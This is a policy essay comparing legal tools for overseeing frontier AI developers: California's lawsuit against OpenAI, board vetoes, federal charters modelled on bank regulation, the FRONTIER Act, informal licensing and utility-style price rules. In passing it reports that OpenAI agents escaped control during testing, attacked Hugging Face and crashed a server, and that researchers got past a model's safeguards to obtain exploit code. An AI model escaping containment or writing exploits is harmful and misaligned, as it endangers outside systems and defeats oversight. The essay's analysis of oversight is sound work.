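The first calls for enforcement came from outside government. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the deal in light of evidence from the Musk trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and served a subpoena on 30 September.

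On 16 November Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the company. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announces claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, and does not mention the memorandum. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. His office also complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, so regular meetings with executives evidently did not give it all the information it wanted.

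OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California wants court orders to end the practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if a judge counted 80 incidents as the violations, or $2.5 billion if the judge counted a million misled users. The court orders would probably matter more than the penalties because they could govern how OpenAI tests models.

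OpenAI disputes the premise of California's suit against it. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The memorandum mostly covers who decides, and its clearest power is over releases, whereas the July attack came from models still in testing. General consumer and nuisance law binds the company directly, covers conduct inside the laboratory and carries money penalties. But it applies after the harm, and a judge has to work out what testing would have been adequate.

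A specific statute can settle that question in advance, unless it leaves the answer to the company. California's SB 53 does so by having developers write the frameworks they must follow. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI published a second framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and Europe's code. It is narrower than the older one and largely leaves out models that only staff use. A company can therefore reduce what the law requires of it by writing a weaker document. Breaches can also be hard to prove. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and the company denied it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

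### A blocked release, traced through each instrument

Suppose a risk committee votes two to one to block a model four days before its release. The chief executive announces that the release will go ahead, and within two days most of the staff have threatened to join a competitor.

If a veto over a release rests on a board resolution, a bare majority of the directors can repeal it two days beforehand, and the release is then lawful. Shareholders could sue the directors who voted for repeal, but the business judgment rule would probably protect them.

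Bylaws give the committee slightly more time, but only if the certificate of incorporation doesn't let directors amend them. Even if only shareholders can amend them, the owners of a private company can usually do so by written consent within a day, and many of the signers would be employees who want the release.

If a Delaware company's certificate of incorporation gives trustees a veto over releasing a model, and the trustees hold a special share whose rights cannot be reduced without their vote, the chief executive cannot quickly remove the veto. If the executive tries to release the model anyway, the trustees can ask the Court of Chancery for an emergency order, which it can issue within days. An executive who defies the order risks punishment for contempt. An order issued after release is still useful if the company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can withdraw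 the model, but it comes too late if the company has published the weights.

However, courts do not force people to keep working for a company, and California does not enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. Even after winning in court, the trustees might give in to save the company. OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to fire Sam Altman in 2023, but they reinstated him after most employees threatened to leave.

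A contract is only effective if the party it protects is willing to sue. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's board would have to enforce its rights against the company, but most of its members also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit could also dismiss the company's directors, but many of them are on its own board. If the nonprofit did sue, it would need a court order requiring the company to keep its promises, because a charity would struggle to prove that an unsafe release caused it a financial loss.

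Such an order can be hard to get. When Ben & Jerry's directors tried in 2022 to stop Unilever's deal with the Israeli licensee, a federal judge refused to freeze the deal because the directors had not shown irreparable harm. A safety contract should therefore state that any breach causes irreparable harm and entitles the holder to an immediate order. Delaware courts often accept such clauses.

Under an agreement like California's, a committee member could call the attorney general on Monday evening. The attorney general can go to court without the nonprofit's permission and owns no shares that would become worthless if the staff left. He would ask a San Francisco judge to order the nonprofit to use its contract and, if necessary, its power to remove directors. That is an indirect route when there are only four days to act. He might also hesitate because the California memorandum records OpenAI's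 promise to keep its headquarters and expand in the state, and a company in revolt could threaten to leave. A drafter should make the operating company a party and let the attorney general seek an order against it directly.

Whether a statute would stop the release depends on its penalty. A fine as small as SB 53's would not, but an immediate court order, with personal penalties for an executive who ignored it, probably would. A national statute that binds every developer would also weaken the staff's threat to leave, which none of the private instruments can do. A California statute would not apply if they moved to a laboratory that trained and released its models entirely outside the state.

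## Requiring a federal charter

A national law could bind staff who leave for a laboratory in another state and set rules for the board of any American company. A federal charter is a national government's permission to exist as a corporation or to operate, which comes with conditions and can be revoked. People use the term loosely in debates about AI, so anyone drafting a law has to specify which legal tool they mean.

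### Incorporation, licence or registration

A federal charter creates a company under national law, so Congress decides how the board works. For Comsat, Congress had the president appoint some of the directors. Delaware corporate law applies only where Congress allows it.

A licence permits a company to carry out an activity, such as running a nuclear reactor or a television station. The company can be incorporated anywhere, but it needs an agency's approval before it starts, and the agency can attach conditions or withdraw its approval.

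Registration only requires a company to identify itself and accept certain duties. An American food factory, for example, must register with the Food and Drug Administration but does not need the agency's approval to open.

If the government has doubts about a company, a company that needs a licence has to wait until the agency decides, while a registered company can carry on until the government finds a legal ground to stop it. This difference matters more than what the document is called when a model could do irreversible harm.

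### A bank from application to closure

A national bank charter both incorporates a bank and licenses it to operate. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, has issued these charters since 1863.

A bank's founders submit a business plan, three years of financial projections, and the backgrounds and finances of the proposed directors, managers and main investors. The public can comment. The OCC aims to decide within about four months. It first gives successful applicants a preliminary approval with conditions, such as a minimum level of capital. The founders then raise the money, hire staff, obtain deposit insurance and pass an inspection before they open. In its early years the bank needs the OCC's consent to depart significantly from its plan.

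Examiners inspect most banks every 12 to 18 months and work all year inside the largest ones. They can tell a board to fix a problem, order it to do so, fine the bank, or ban a manager from the industry. A 1991 law requires them to act as a bank's capital shrinks. Once tangible equity falls to 2% of assets, they must generally close the bank within 90 days. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) then takes over and usually sells the deposits to another bank, often over a weekend.

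Each step has a possible counterpart for a frontier developer.

| Step | National bank | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Takes deposits | Spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced AI |
| Owners and managers | The OCC vets them, and later buyers of large stakes must give notice | The same, including suppliers whose contracts give them control |
| Conditions | Minimum capital and an agreed business plan | A committee veto in the company's certificate, outside evaluators, and consent before a much larger training run |
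| Examination | Inspections, with resident teams at the largest banks | A resident team that sees internal models and test records |
| Corrective orders | Fines, limits on growth, removal of managers | A cap on computing power, a halt to internal use, removal of a manager who bypassed a test |
| Loss of charter | The FDIC takes over and sells the bank | A custodian secures the models and keeps the approved ones running |

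The best argument for a federal charter is that it can carry conditions. If managers ignore a private veto, someone has to sue to enforce it, and safety directors without shares usually cannot. If the veto were a condition of the company's federal charter, the regulator could enforce it directly, and no vote of directors or shareholders could remove it.

Vetting owners is difficult because they can hide who is backing them. In the early 1980s, investors from the Middle East assured the Federal Reserve that the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) would not control the American banking group they were buying. BCCI had secretly financed them, and regulators took about ten years to establish this. Hidden influence over an AI developer might come from a chip contract instead of a loan, so applicants should have to disclose both.

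The power to limit growth may be the most useful on the list. After Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, the Federal Reserve barred the bank in 2018 from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets and kept the cap until 2025. The bank went on serving customers but had a strong reason to fix its controls. A similar order could stop a developer from training anything larger than its last approved model while letting it keep selling that model.

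Regulators rarely revoke the charter of a large bank that is still solvent. TD Bank's American arm pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to launder money, a crime that allows the OCC to consider ending a charter, but the OCC capped the assets of TD's American banks instead. A regulator would be at least as reluctant to close a developer that hospitals and government departments relied on. Selling the developer's models to a competitor would concentrate the industry further. Drafters should therefore let the regulator revoke the right to train new models separately from the right to run existing ones.

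### Nader's plan and Warren's bill

Proposals for federal chartering of big business date back at least to 1910, when President William Howard Taft asked Congress for a national incorporation law. Ralph Nader, Mark Green and Joel Seligman revived the idea in *Taming the Giant Corporation* (1976). They argued that states competed for incorporation fees by letting managers do as they liked, and that only Congress could end the competition.

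Their plan covered companies with more than $250 million in yearly sales or more than 10,000 employees, about 700 in all. Each company would have had nine full-time outside directors, each responsible for a subject such as employee welfare, consumer protection or compliance with the law. The charter would also have required far more disclosure, protected employees' civil liberties and tackled concentrated markets.

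The Senate Commerce Committee held hearings in 1976, but Congress never passed a chartering law. The plan called for many changes at once and gave 700 large companies a reason to fight it. Reformers also disagreed with each other. William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, criticised Delaware as harshly as Nader did but wanted federal minimum standards instead of federal charters. Ralph Winter, a Yale law professor, replied that competition between states helped shareholders, since investors would pay less for companies in states with bad law.

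Congress also had milder remedies for the bribery scandals that had given the campaign momentum. It banned foreign bribery in 1977, and the New York Stock Exchange began to require independent audit committees. A broader Corporate Democracy Act failed in 1980, and politics then turned towards deregulation. An AI charter would face fewer opponents, because it would cover perhaps five to ten companies. But those companies are rich, and lawmakers could again settle for a milder remedy.

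Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Accountable Capitalism Act* (2018) would require a federal charter for every company with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. Directors would have to consider employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Employees would elect at least 40% of the board, and political spending would need the approval of 75% of both directors and shareholders. A state attorney general could ask the federal government to revoke the charter of a company guilty of repeated, egregious and illegal misconduct. Warren has reintroduced the bill, but no committee has approved it.

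Warren's bill would require both OpenAI and Anthropic to get a federal charter. Workers would elect 40% of directors, which rounds up to three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. The outside trust already fills four, so the founders would lose all of their seats unless the board grew. The bill would do much less about dangerous models. Its duty to consider all stakeholders resembles the one public benefit corporations already have, and a charter would be revoked only after repeated lawbreaking, which is too late to prevent a harm that happens once.

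### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan come closest to a theory of charters for AI, although they do not propose charters. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, they argue that the law should apply to large developers as whole companies rather than to particular models or uses.

They mainly criticize compute thresholds, which apply a law to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which performed better by spending more time on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding, although its training almost certainly used less computing power than the threshold.

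The amount of training compute is also hard to define. A developer might generate training data with another model, restart a failed run, or let a model keep learning after release, and a statute would have to specify whether the compute used in each case counts. A law triggered by dangerous model behaviour would be worse, because it would give companies a reason not to look for that behaviour.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They point out that American law treats drugs and banks differently for a good reason. A manufacturer's later actions do not make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory, but a bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's controls fail. An AI service is more like the bank's product. Company-wide rules also cover hazards that are not tied to a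 single model, such as a stolen algorithm, a saboteur on the staff, or managers quietly abolishing a safety committee.

A company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already look through such arrangements, and that evasion would be obvious because there are so few developers. They admit they have no good answer to the other objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. If a small laboratory could cheaply build a model that helps people make biological weapons, the charter requirement would not cover it.

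The paper takes no position on how strict the rules should be. Its examples range from disclosure, through a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to inspections like those at nuclear plants.

Few proposals would require a federal charter for AI developers in particular. Most of the well-known ones would require a licence instead. Sam Altman told senators in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke those licences, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a licensing framework that September. Two years after his testimony, Altman agreed at another Senate hearing that requiring government approval for releases would be "disastrous". Anyone drafting a federal charter requirement for AI developers will have to draw on Nader's and Warren's plans and on banking law.

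### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the pending bill closest to a federal charter requirement. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties. The bill combines a compute threshold with tests of company size.

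| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has begun training a model that meets the 10^26-operation threshold | A safety report with each new model released; reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A published safety framework, registration, a yearly outside audit, and regular reports on the risks of internal use |
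| Very large | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

To register under the bill, a large developer files a statement of its owners and contacts. It may not train or run a frontier model without a current statement, but the Commerce Department cannot refuse one because it thinks the company is unsafe. The specific fine for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company that has spent a billion dollars.

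The verifiers are private organisations, licensed by the Commerce Department, that judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, including for models that only staff use. Each report goes to the government and the company at the same time, so managers cannot soften it first. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problem, and the verifier then gives an opinion on the response. A verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless it had flagged the defect and recommended an adequate fix, so it has a strong reason to report problems in writing.

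However, the developer chooses and pays its verifier, whereas a bank cannot choose its examiner. The bill also does not expressly require a developer to follow the verifier's recommendations. The standard for adequate safeguards requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The early release in the invented example, with its expected harm of $50 billion, could meet this standard if hundreds of millions of people together gained more than that from the model.

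The size tests have the same gap as the Sanders bill, because a laboratory that sells nothing stays in the lowest tier however much it spends. If it also releases nothing, it only has to report incidents to the government. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, based on spending alone, would close this gap. The department may raise the thresholds but not lower them, though it would need to lower them if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

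Section 8 gives the Secretary of Commerce the bill's strongest power. If the secretary finds that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary can suspend its development, release or internal use. Such a risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Each day of violation can bring a $10 million penalty, and wilful violators face up to ten years in prison. Those penalties might stop a chief executive determined to release a model that the company's own committee had blocked.

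If OpenAI had recognised a loss of control when its agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the bill would have required a report by 7 July, the day the company restarted the evaluations. The bill would not have made the company wait for a reply before restarting. A charter could go further by adopting the restart rule from the risk committee's veto clause and also requiring an examiner's consent. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models because of the attack on Hugging Face.

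The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. The ban expressly covers any requirement to obtain approval before a release, so California could no longer require developers to have releases independently certified first. The bill has no whistleblower protection of its own. It also does not regulate who sits on a developer's board or what directors can block, so a drafter who wants a charter would have to add the power to refuse one, conditions on governance, and a review of owners.

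Subramanyam hoped for a committee vote in September. Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Like the Sanders bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Permission without a statute

While Congress debated, the executive branch began to decide which models Americans could use. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test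 of hacking ability. The order expressly barred its use to create a mandatory licence.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released that week. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. The analysis describes the action as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

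Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that older and weaker models could do the same. The company still trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and promised the government early access to future models, dedicated staff and computing power. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

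On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without waiting for an order. It got the go-ahead for a broad release about two weeks later. OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026).

Critics called this de facto licensing, a phrase Lee (2026) used that month in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, made the fullest case for that description in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It points out that the administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but would not publish it. Officials could in principle give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and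 refuse the other's, without anyone outside knowing. Nothing suggests that they have done so.

The label fairly describes what the two companies faced in June, since neither could sell its newest model freely until officials agreed. But a bank applicant knows the criteria, can answer objections and receives a decision it can challenge, while Anthropic had 90 minutes. HSF Kramer advises other companies that negotiating may work faster than suing. That may be sound advice, but it also means that no judge is likely to review the government's reasons.

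The case for a statute is stronger than it was a year ago, even for people who dislike licensing, because the federal government has shown that it can delay a model's release without one. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Anthropic also asked for a "durable, transparent process".

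The FRONTIER Act would protect developers less than it seems to. Its emergency power would be the only lawful way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but an official could cite espionage or trade policy instead and argue that the limit did not apply. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. The company could request a hearing at the department, which would have 30 days to rule. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar order might end before anyone had decided whether it was justified. The bill should name export controls in the clause that makes the emergency power exclusive, and let a judge hear an urgent challenge within a few days.

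### What bank charters prevented

More than 1,600 insured American banks failed or needed help between 1980 and 1994, even though they all had charters. But how strictly regulators granted charters does seem to have mattered. They granted them more freely in the 1980s, and according to the FDIC's history of the period, about 16% of the banks chartered from 1980 to 1990 had failed by 1994, against about 8% of those already open in 1979. The looser policy explains only part of the difference, because new banks are fragile anyway and many opened in Texas and other states with severe slumps.

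Bank supervision was weakest where examiners saw a problem and did not force a change. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. It held a state charter, but the Federal Reserve supervised it. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act could also issue findings that go unanswered. The 1991 banking law offers a remedy by tying action to a bank's capital ratio, which leaves supervisors little discretion to wait. AI has no measure as good, but a statute could still set simple triggers, such as a model accessing an outside system without permission or a safety finding staying open for 90 days.

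Depositors in failed banks have rarely lost insured money since the 1930s, and the FDIC can close a bank on Friday and reopen it under another name on Monday. Much of the credit belongs to deposit insurance, so it is harder to see what chartering achieved. The lesson for an AI developer is to write the closing plan before the first charter is granted, including who holds the models, who pays the staff to guard them and which services continue.

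### Newcomers, capture and competence

Licensing can protect companies that already have a licence from new competitors. More than 100 new banks opened in America in a typical year between 1990 and 2008, but only seven opened in total from 2009 to 2013. Bankers blamed the rules that followed the financial crisis, but Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that low interest rates and a weak economy would have caused at least three-quarters of the decline anyway. The remainder still matters, and it would be larger if the charter applied to small companies. A $1 billion threshold exempts start-ups until they can afford lawyers to help them comply. It might also tempt a growing developer to stay just below the line or sell itself to a much larger company, so the duties should rise in stages, as they do in the FRONTIER Act.

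Regulators can adopt the views of the companies they regulate. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is funded by fees from the banks it charters, and banks can switch regulators. In 2007, Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which many people considered more lenient. Countrywide nearly collapsed within the year, and Congress later abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. A single agency should issue all AI charters so that companies cannot switch to a more lenient regulator.

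Developers are already helping to write the rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would adopt the main provisions of state laws such as SB 53, prevent states from adding their own, and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. The FRONTIER Act also adopts ideas from state laws and limits the states. This does not prove that OpenAI shaped the Act, whose verifiers and suspension orders go well beyond disclosure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory third-party testing (Tech Policy Press, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Company support is not a reason to reject a rule, but drafters should check which duties the supporting companies already meet and which rivals do not meet them.

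The agency would need staff who understand the models. Ball and Ramakrishnan list the government's lack of technical expertise among the main reasons to concentrate on a few developers. In June a House committee approved a bill that would establish the testing office in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Resident examiners would cost more. Placing 40 examiners at each of six developers, at $400,000 a year each for salary and support, would cost $96 million a year, or $16 million per developer. That is about 0.5 per cent of the yearly spending of a company that just reaches the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Fees could cover the cost, if Congress set the rate so that the agency's budget did not depend on pleasing the companies.

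Even a skilled agency can be misused by the officials who control it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce chooses the official in charge and can issue or withdraw a suspension order without that official's agreement. A president could use this control to punish one developer or protect another. Publishing every refusal, condition and suspension, with its reasons, would not prevent this, but it would make favouritism easier to prove in court.

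### Developers who leave

A company could easily escape a charter requirement that relied on incorporation alone, since it can move its legal home with some paperwork and a tax bill. The licence requirement should instead apply to any company that trains a model in the United States, runs one in an American data centre, or sells access to American customers. Foreign banks need permission to open branches in the country for the same reason.

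Leaving the United States entirely would be expensive, because a developer would have to give up American customers and find chips, power and staff elsewhere. RANE's analysts worry more about lost sales than about departures, and warn that limits on releases could help Chinese rivals win. The June order gives this warning some support. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the American government after its Canadian teams lost access to Anthropic's models, and HSF Kramer expects companies abroad to question whether they can rely on American AI. Customers can plan around a published review with a fixed deadline much more easily than around a sudden order.

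A charter cannot reach a foreign laboratory that publishes its model's weights, because Americans can download it and run it themselves. For that case, Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack. A charter would still govern the developers of the most capable models as long as American companies keep their lead.

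## Regulating AI developers as public utilities

A federal charter lets the government decide who may build advanced AI. Public-utility regulation also lets it control a private company's prices and investment, and require the company to serve customers it might otherwise turn away. Most people who propose this for AI want to stop a few large companies from abusing their power. Whether it would also make those companies more careful depends largely on how the regulator sets prices.

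### The utility bargain

One electricity network can serve a town more cheaply than two, because a rival would have to duplicate the existing wires street by street. Economists call this a natural monopoly. But a company without rivals could charge far more than its costs. American states therefore let one company distribute electricity in each area and, in return, require it to serve everyone there, treat similar customers alike, charge prices that a state commission has approved, and let the commission review its investments.

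In *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S.* (2024), Joskow and Schmalensee trace state utility commissions to 1905. Each commission has three to seven members, usually chosen by the governor, and holds hearings much as a court does. Commissions can refuse to let customers pay for unreasonable spending. In 2023, for example, Georgia's commission disallowed $3.3 billion of the cost of two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant. But commissions know less about a company than its managers do. Their staffs also vary in size, and in a survey of 14 states they ranged from 27 people in Vermont to 1,218 in California.

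According to Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026), private electricity companies pushed for state utility regulation because cities were threatening to take them over. An AI company that faces proposals for public ownership might seek regulation for the same reason. If a developer volunteers to become a utility, a drafter should check whether it expects protection from competitors in return.

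### Utility rules for cloud companies and models

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Cloud companies rent out the computers on which developers train and run models, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market.

One of Narechania and Sitaraman's main proposals would separate the cloud business from the businesses that depend on it, so that Google, for example, could not own both a cloud service and a model developer. Congress imposed a similar rule on railways in 1906, when it barred them from carrying goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. A milder rule would let a company run both businesses but require it to offer every customer the same access at published prices, which a regulator could set. Narechania and Sitaraman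 think separation is easier to enforce, because an official can readily see whether a company owns a forbidden business. Proving that a company gave a rival worse service takes an audit, and the rival may be afraid to complain about its own supplier. They also suggest a public option, a government-run cloud service that would compete with the private ones.

Their main concerns are market power, national security, inequality and democracy, but the cloud rules could also help a cautious board. A supplier legally required to serve a developer on published terms could not threaten to cut off its computing power because the board had delayed a model. A ban on the railway pattern would also stop Amazon and Google from owning shares in Anthropic while selling it computing power. Neither rule would have stopped Microsoft from offering jobs to OpenAI's staff in 2023.

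Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that equal access could apply to models, where it is riskier. A developer that had to treat all customers alike could not easily offer a powerful model to a few trusted partners first, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, or cut off a customer who seemed to be designing a weapon. The law would need a safety exception with published criteria. It would also need an outside body to hear complaints, because a developer could otherwise call any competitor's request unsafe.

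### How a regulator sets the price

A commission usually starts by working out how much revenue the company needs.

**Allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + allowed return × capital**

Operating cost includes wages and fuel, and customers repay it without giving the company a profit on it. Through depreciation, customers repay the cost of equipment over its working life. Capital is the value of the equipment that customers have not yet paid for, and lenders and shareholders receive the allowed return on it.

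Suppose an AI developer spends $20 billion a year on staff and electricity, and owns $100 billion of new chips and data centres that wear out over four years. Depreciation is $25 billion a year. If the commission allows a 9% return, the company may collect 20 + 25 + 0.09 × 100 = $54 billion, of which $9 billion is the return to investors. The table shows how these figures change if the company buys another $10 billion of equipment, or buys nothing for a year, with operating costs unchanged.

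| | Starting point | $10 billion more capital | A year without buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | $100bn | $110bn | $75bn |
| Operating cost | $20bn | $20bn | $20bn |
| Depreciation | $25bn | $27.5bn | $25bn |
| Allowed return at 9% | $9bn | $9.9bn | $6.75bn |
| Allowed revenue | $54bn | $57.4bn | $51.75bn |

The extra $10 billion of capital adds $0.9 billion a year to the allowed profit, so the rule rewards the developer for building more computing capacity. Economists call this problem the Averch-Johnson effect, after Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, who identified it in 1962. It would be worse in AI because chips wear out quickly. A power company that stops building can earn a return on its existing lines for decades, but this developer would lose a quarter of its allowed profit after one year without buying chips.

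The effect occurs only if the allowed return exceeds the return investors require. If they require 7%, the extra capital earns them $0.2 billion a year more than that. If they require 9%, it earns them no more than they require. If they require 12%, as they might for something as risky as AI, the company will struggle to raise the money at all.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, measured the effect using four decades of decisions about American electricity and gas utilities. They estimate that commissions have allowed shareholders one to five percentage points more than the market required, and that each extra point led utilities to own 3% to 4% more capital. On that estimate, a commission two points too generous would lead the invented developer to own roughly $6 billion to $8 billion of extra equipment. The study compared each utility with itself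 over time and found no usable instrumental variable, so other changes may explain part of the link. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis call the investment distortion a largely second-order problem for consumers, who lose much more by overpaying for equipment that the utilities would have owned anyway.

### What price control means for caution

Price control could remove the main financial reason for an early release. In the example of the company worth $850 billion, shareholders gained $10 billion from releasing a model early and expected to lose $8.5 billion from the 1% chance of ruin. If a commission lowered prices enough to pass the $10 billion on to customers, shareholders would still face the expected loss but gain nothing. Even if regulation had cut the company's value to $100 billion, they would expect to lose $1 billion, so a director loyal to them would vote to wait.

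Taylor and Wolak (2012) make the same argument about nuclear plants in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*. An owner who can recover only reasonable costs has little to gain and much to lose from pushing a reactor past its safe limits.

The argument is weaker if the commission adjusts prices slowly, because the company keeps any extra profit until the next review. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities go longer between reviews when the existing return favours them. A developer making extra profit from an early release would have the same reason to delay its next review, so drafters should require a review on a fixed date each year.

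The more basic difficulty is that regulators control a monopolist's prices partly to make it produce more, because a monopolist normally raises its price by selling less. A commission that did its job well would make powerful models cheaper and more widely available, even when a safety regulator wanted fewer people to use them.

A drafter who still wanted price control could change the formula in several ways. The ordinary formula lets the company earn 9% on a chip and nothing on a model tester's salary, so the commission could allow a return on safety spending too. It could also require the company to seek approval before buying equipment for a much larger training run, and exclude unapproved equipment from the capital on which the company earns a return. Or it could lower the allowed return when a safety regulator found a serious breach. For a company with $100 billion in such capital,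 a cut of one percentage point would cost $1 billion a year, a thousand times the maximum fine of $1 million under California's SB 53.

Regulators would have a harder time in court defending a return so low that the company could not afford to expand. Since a 1944 Supreme Court decision, they have had to give companies a reasonable chance to recover efficient costs and earn a fair return.

### Three overseers for a nuclear plant

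The American nuclear industry divides these jobs among separate bodies.

| Body | Who runs it | What it oversees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| State commissions and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Mostly appointed officials | Prices and costs, where the law still controls them | Refuse to let customers pay for a cost |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Five commissioners appointed by the president | Reactor safety | Refuse, suspend or revoke a licence |
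| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Chief executives of utilities | Performance beyond the legal minimum | Inspect, grade and embarrass its members |

Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) describes public concern that promotion had overshadowed regulation, and Congress responded by creating the NRC solely to regulate. An AI agency responsible for both safety and cheap, plentiful computing would have the same conflict. So might the Commerce Department, which traditionally promotes American business and would hold the safety powers in the FRONTIER Act.

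Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They feared that another accident anywhere would close every plant, and one chief executive told the others that each company was "a hostage of every other licensee". INPO now has about 300 staff and 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). Its teams examine matters that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually does not, such as how well a company's head office is run.

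Taylor and Wolak describe how INPO gets results without legal power. At a yearly meeting, its president shows the chief executives everyone's grades, from the best plants to the worst. One executive called the method "management by embarrassment". INPO at first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, but its inspectors softened their language to spare the executives. It now sends each report only to the plant's owner, and its head thinks the discussions have become franker. The public cannot read the reports, so it has to trust that somebody acts on them.

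INPO's inspectors found serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and found them again a year later. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive and then set up an industry panel, whose harsh report led the board of directors to push out the top managers. The NRC had already ordered the plant to shut in 1987, after learning that operators slept on duty, so the directors also had to deal with the shutdown. Private inspectors may need the backing of a regulator that can order a shutdown.

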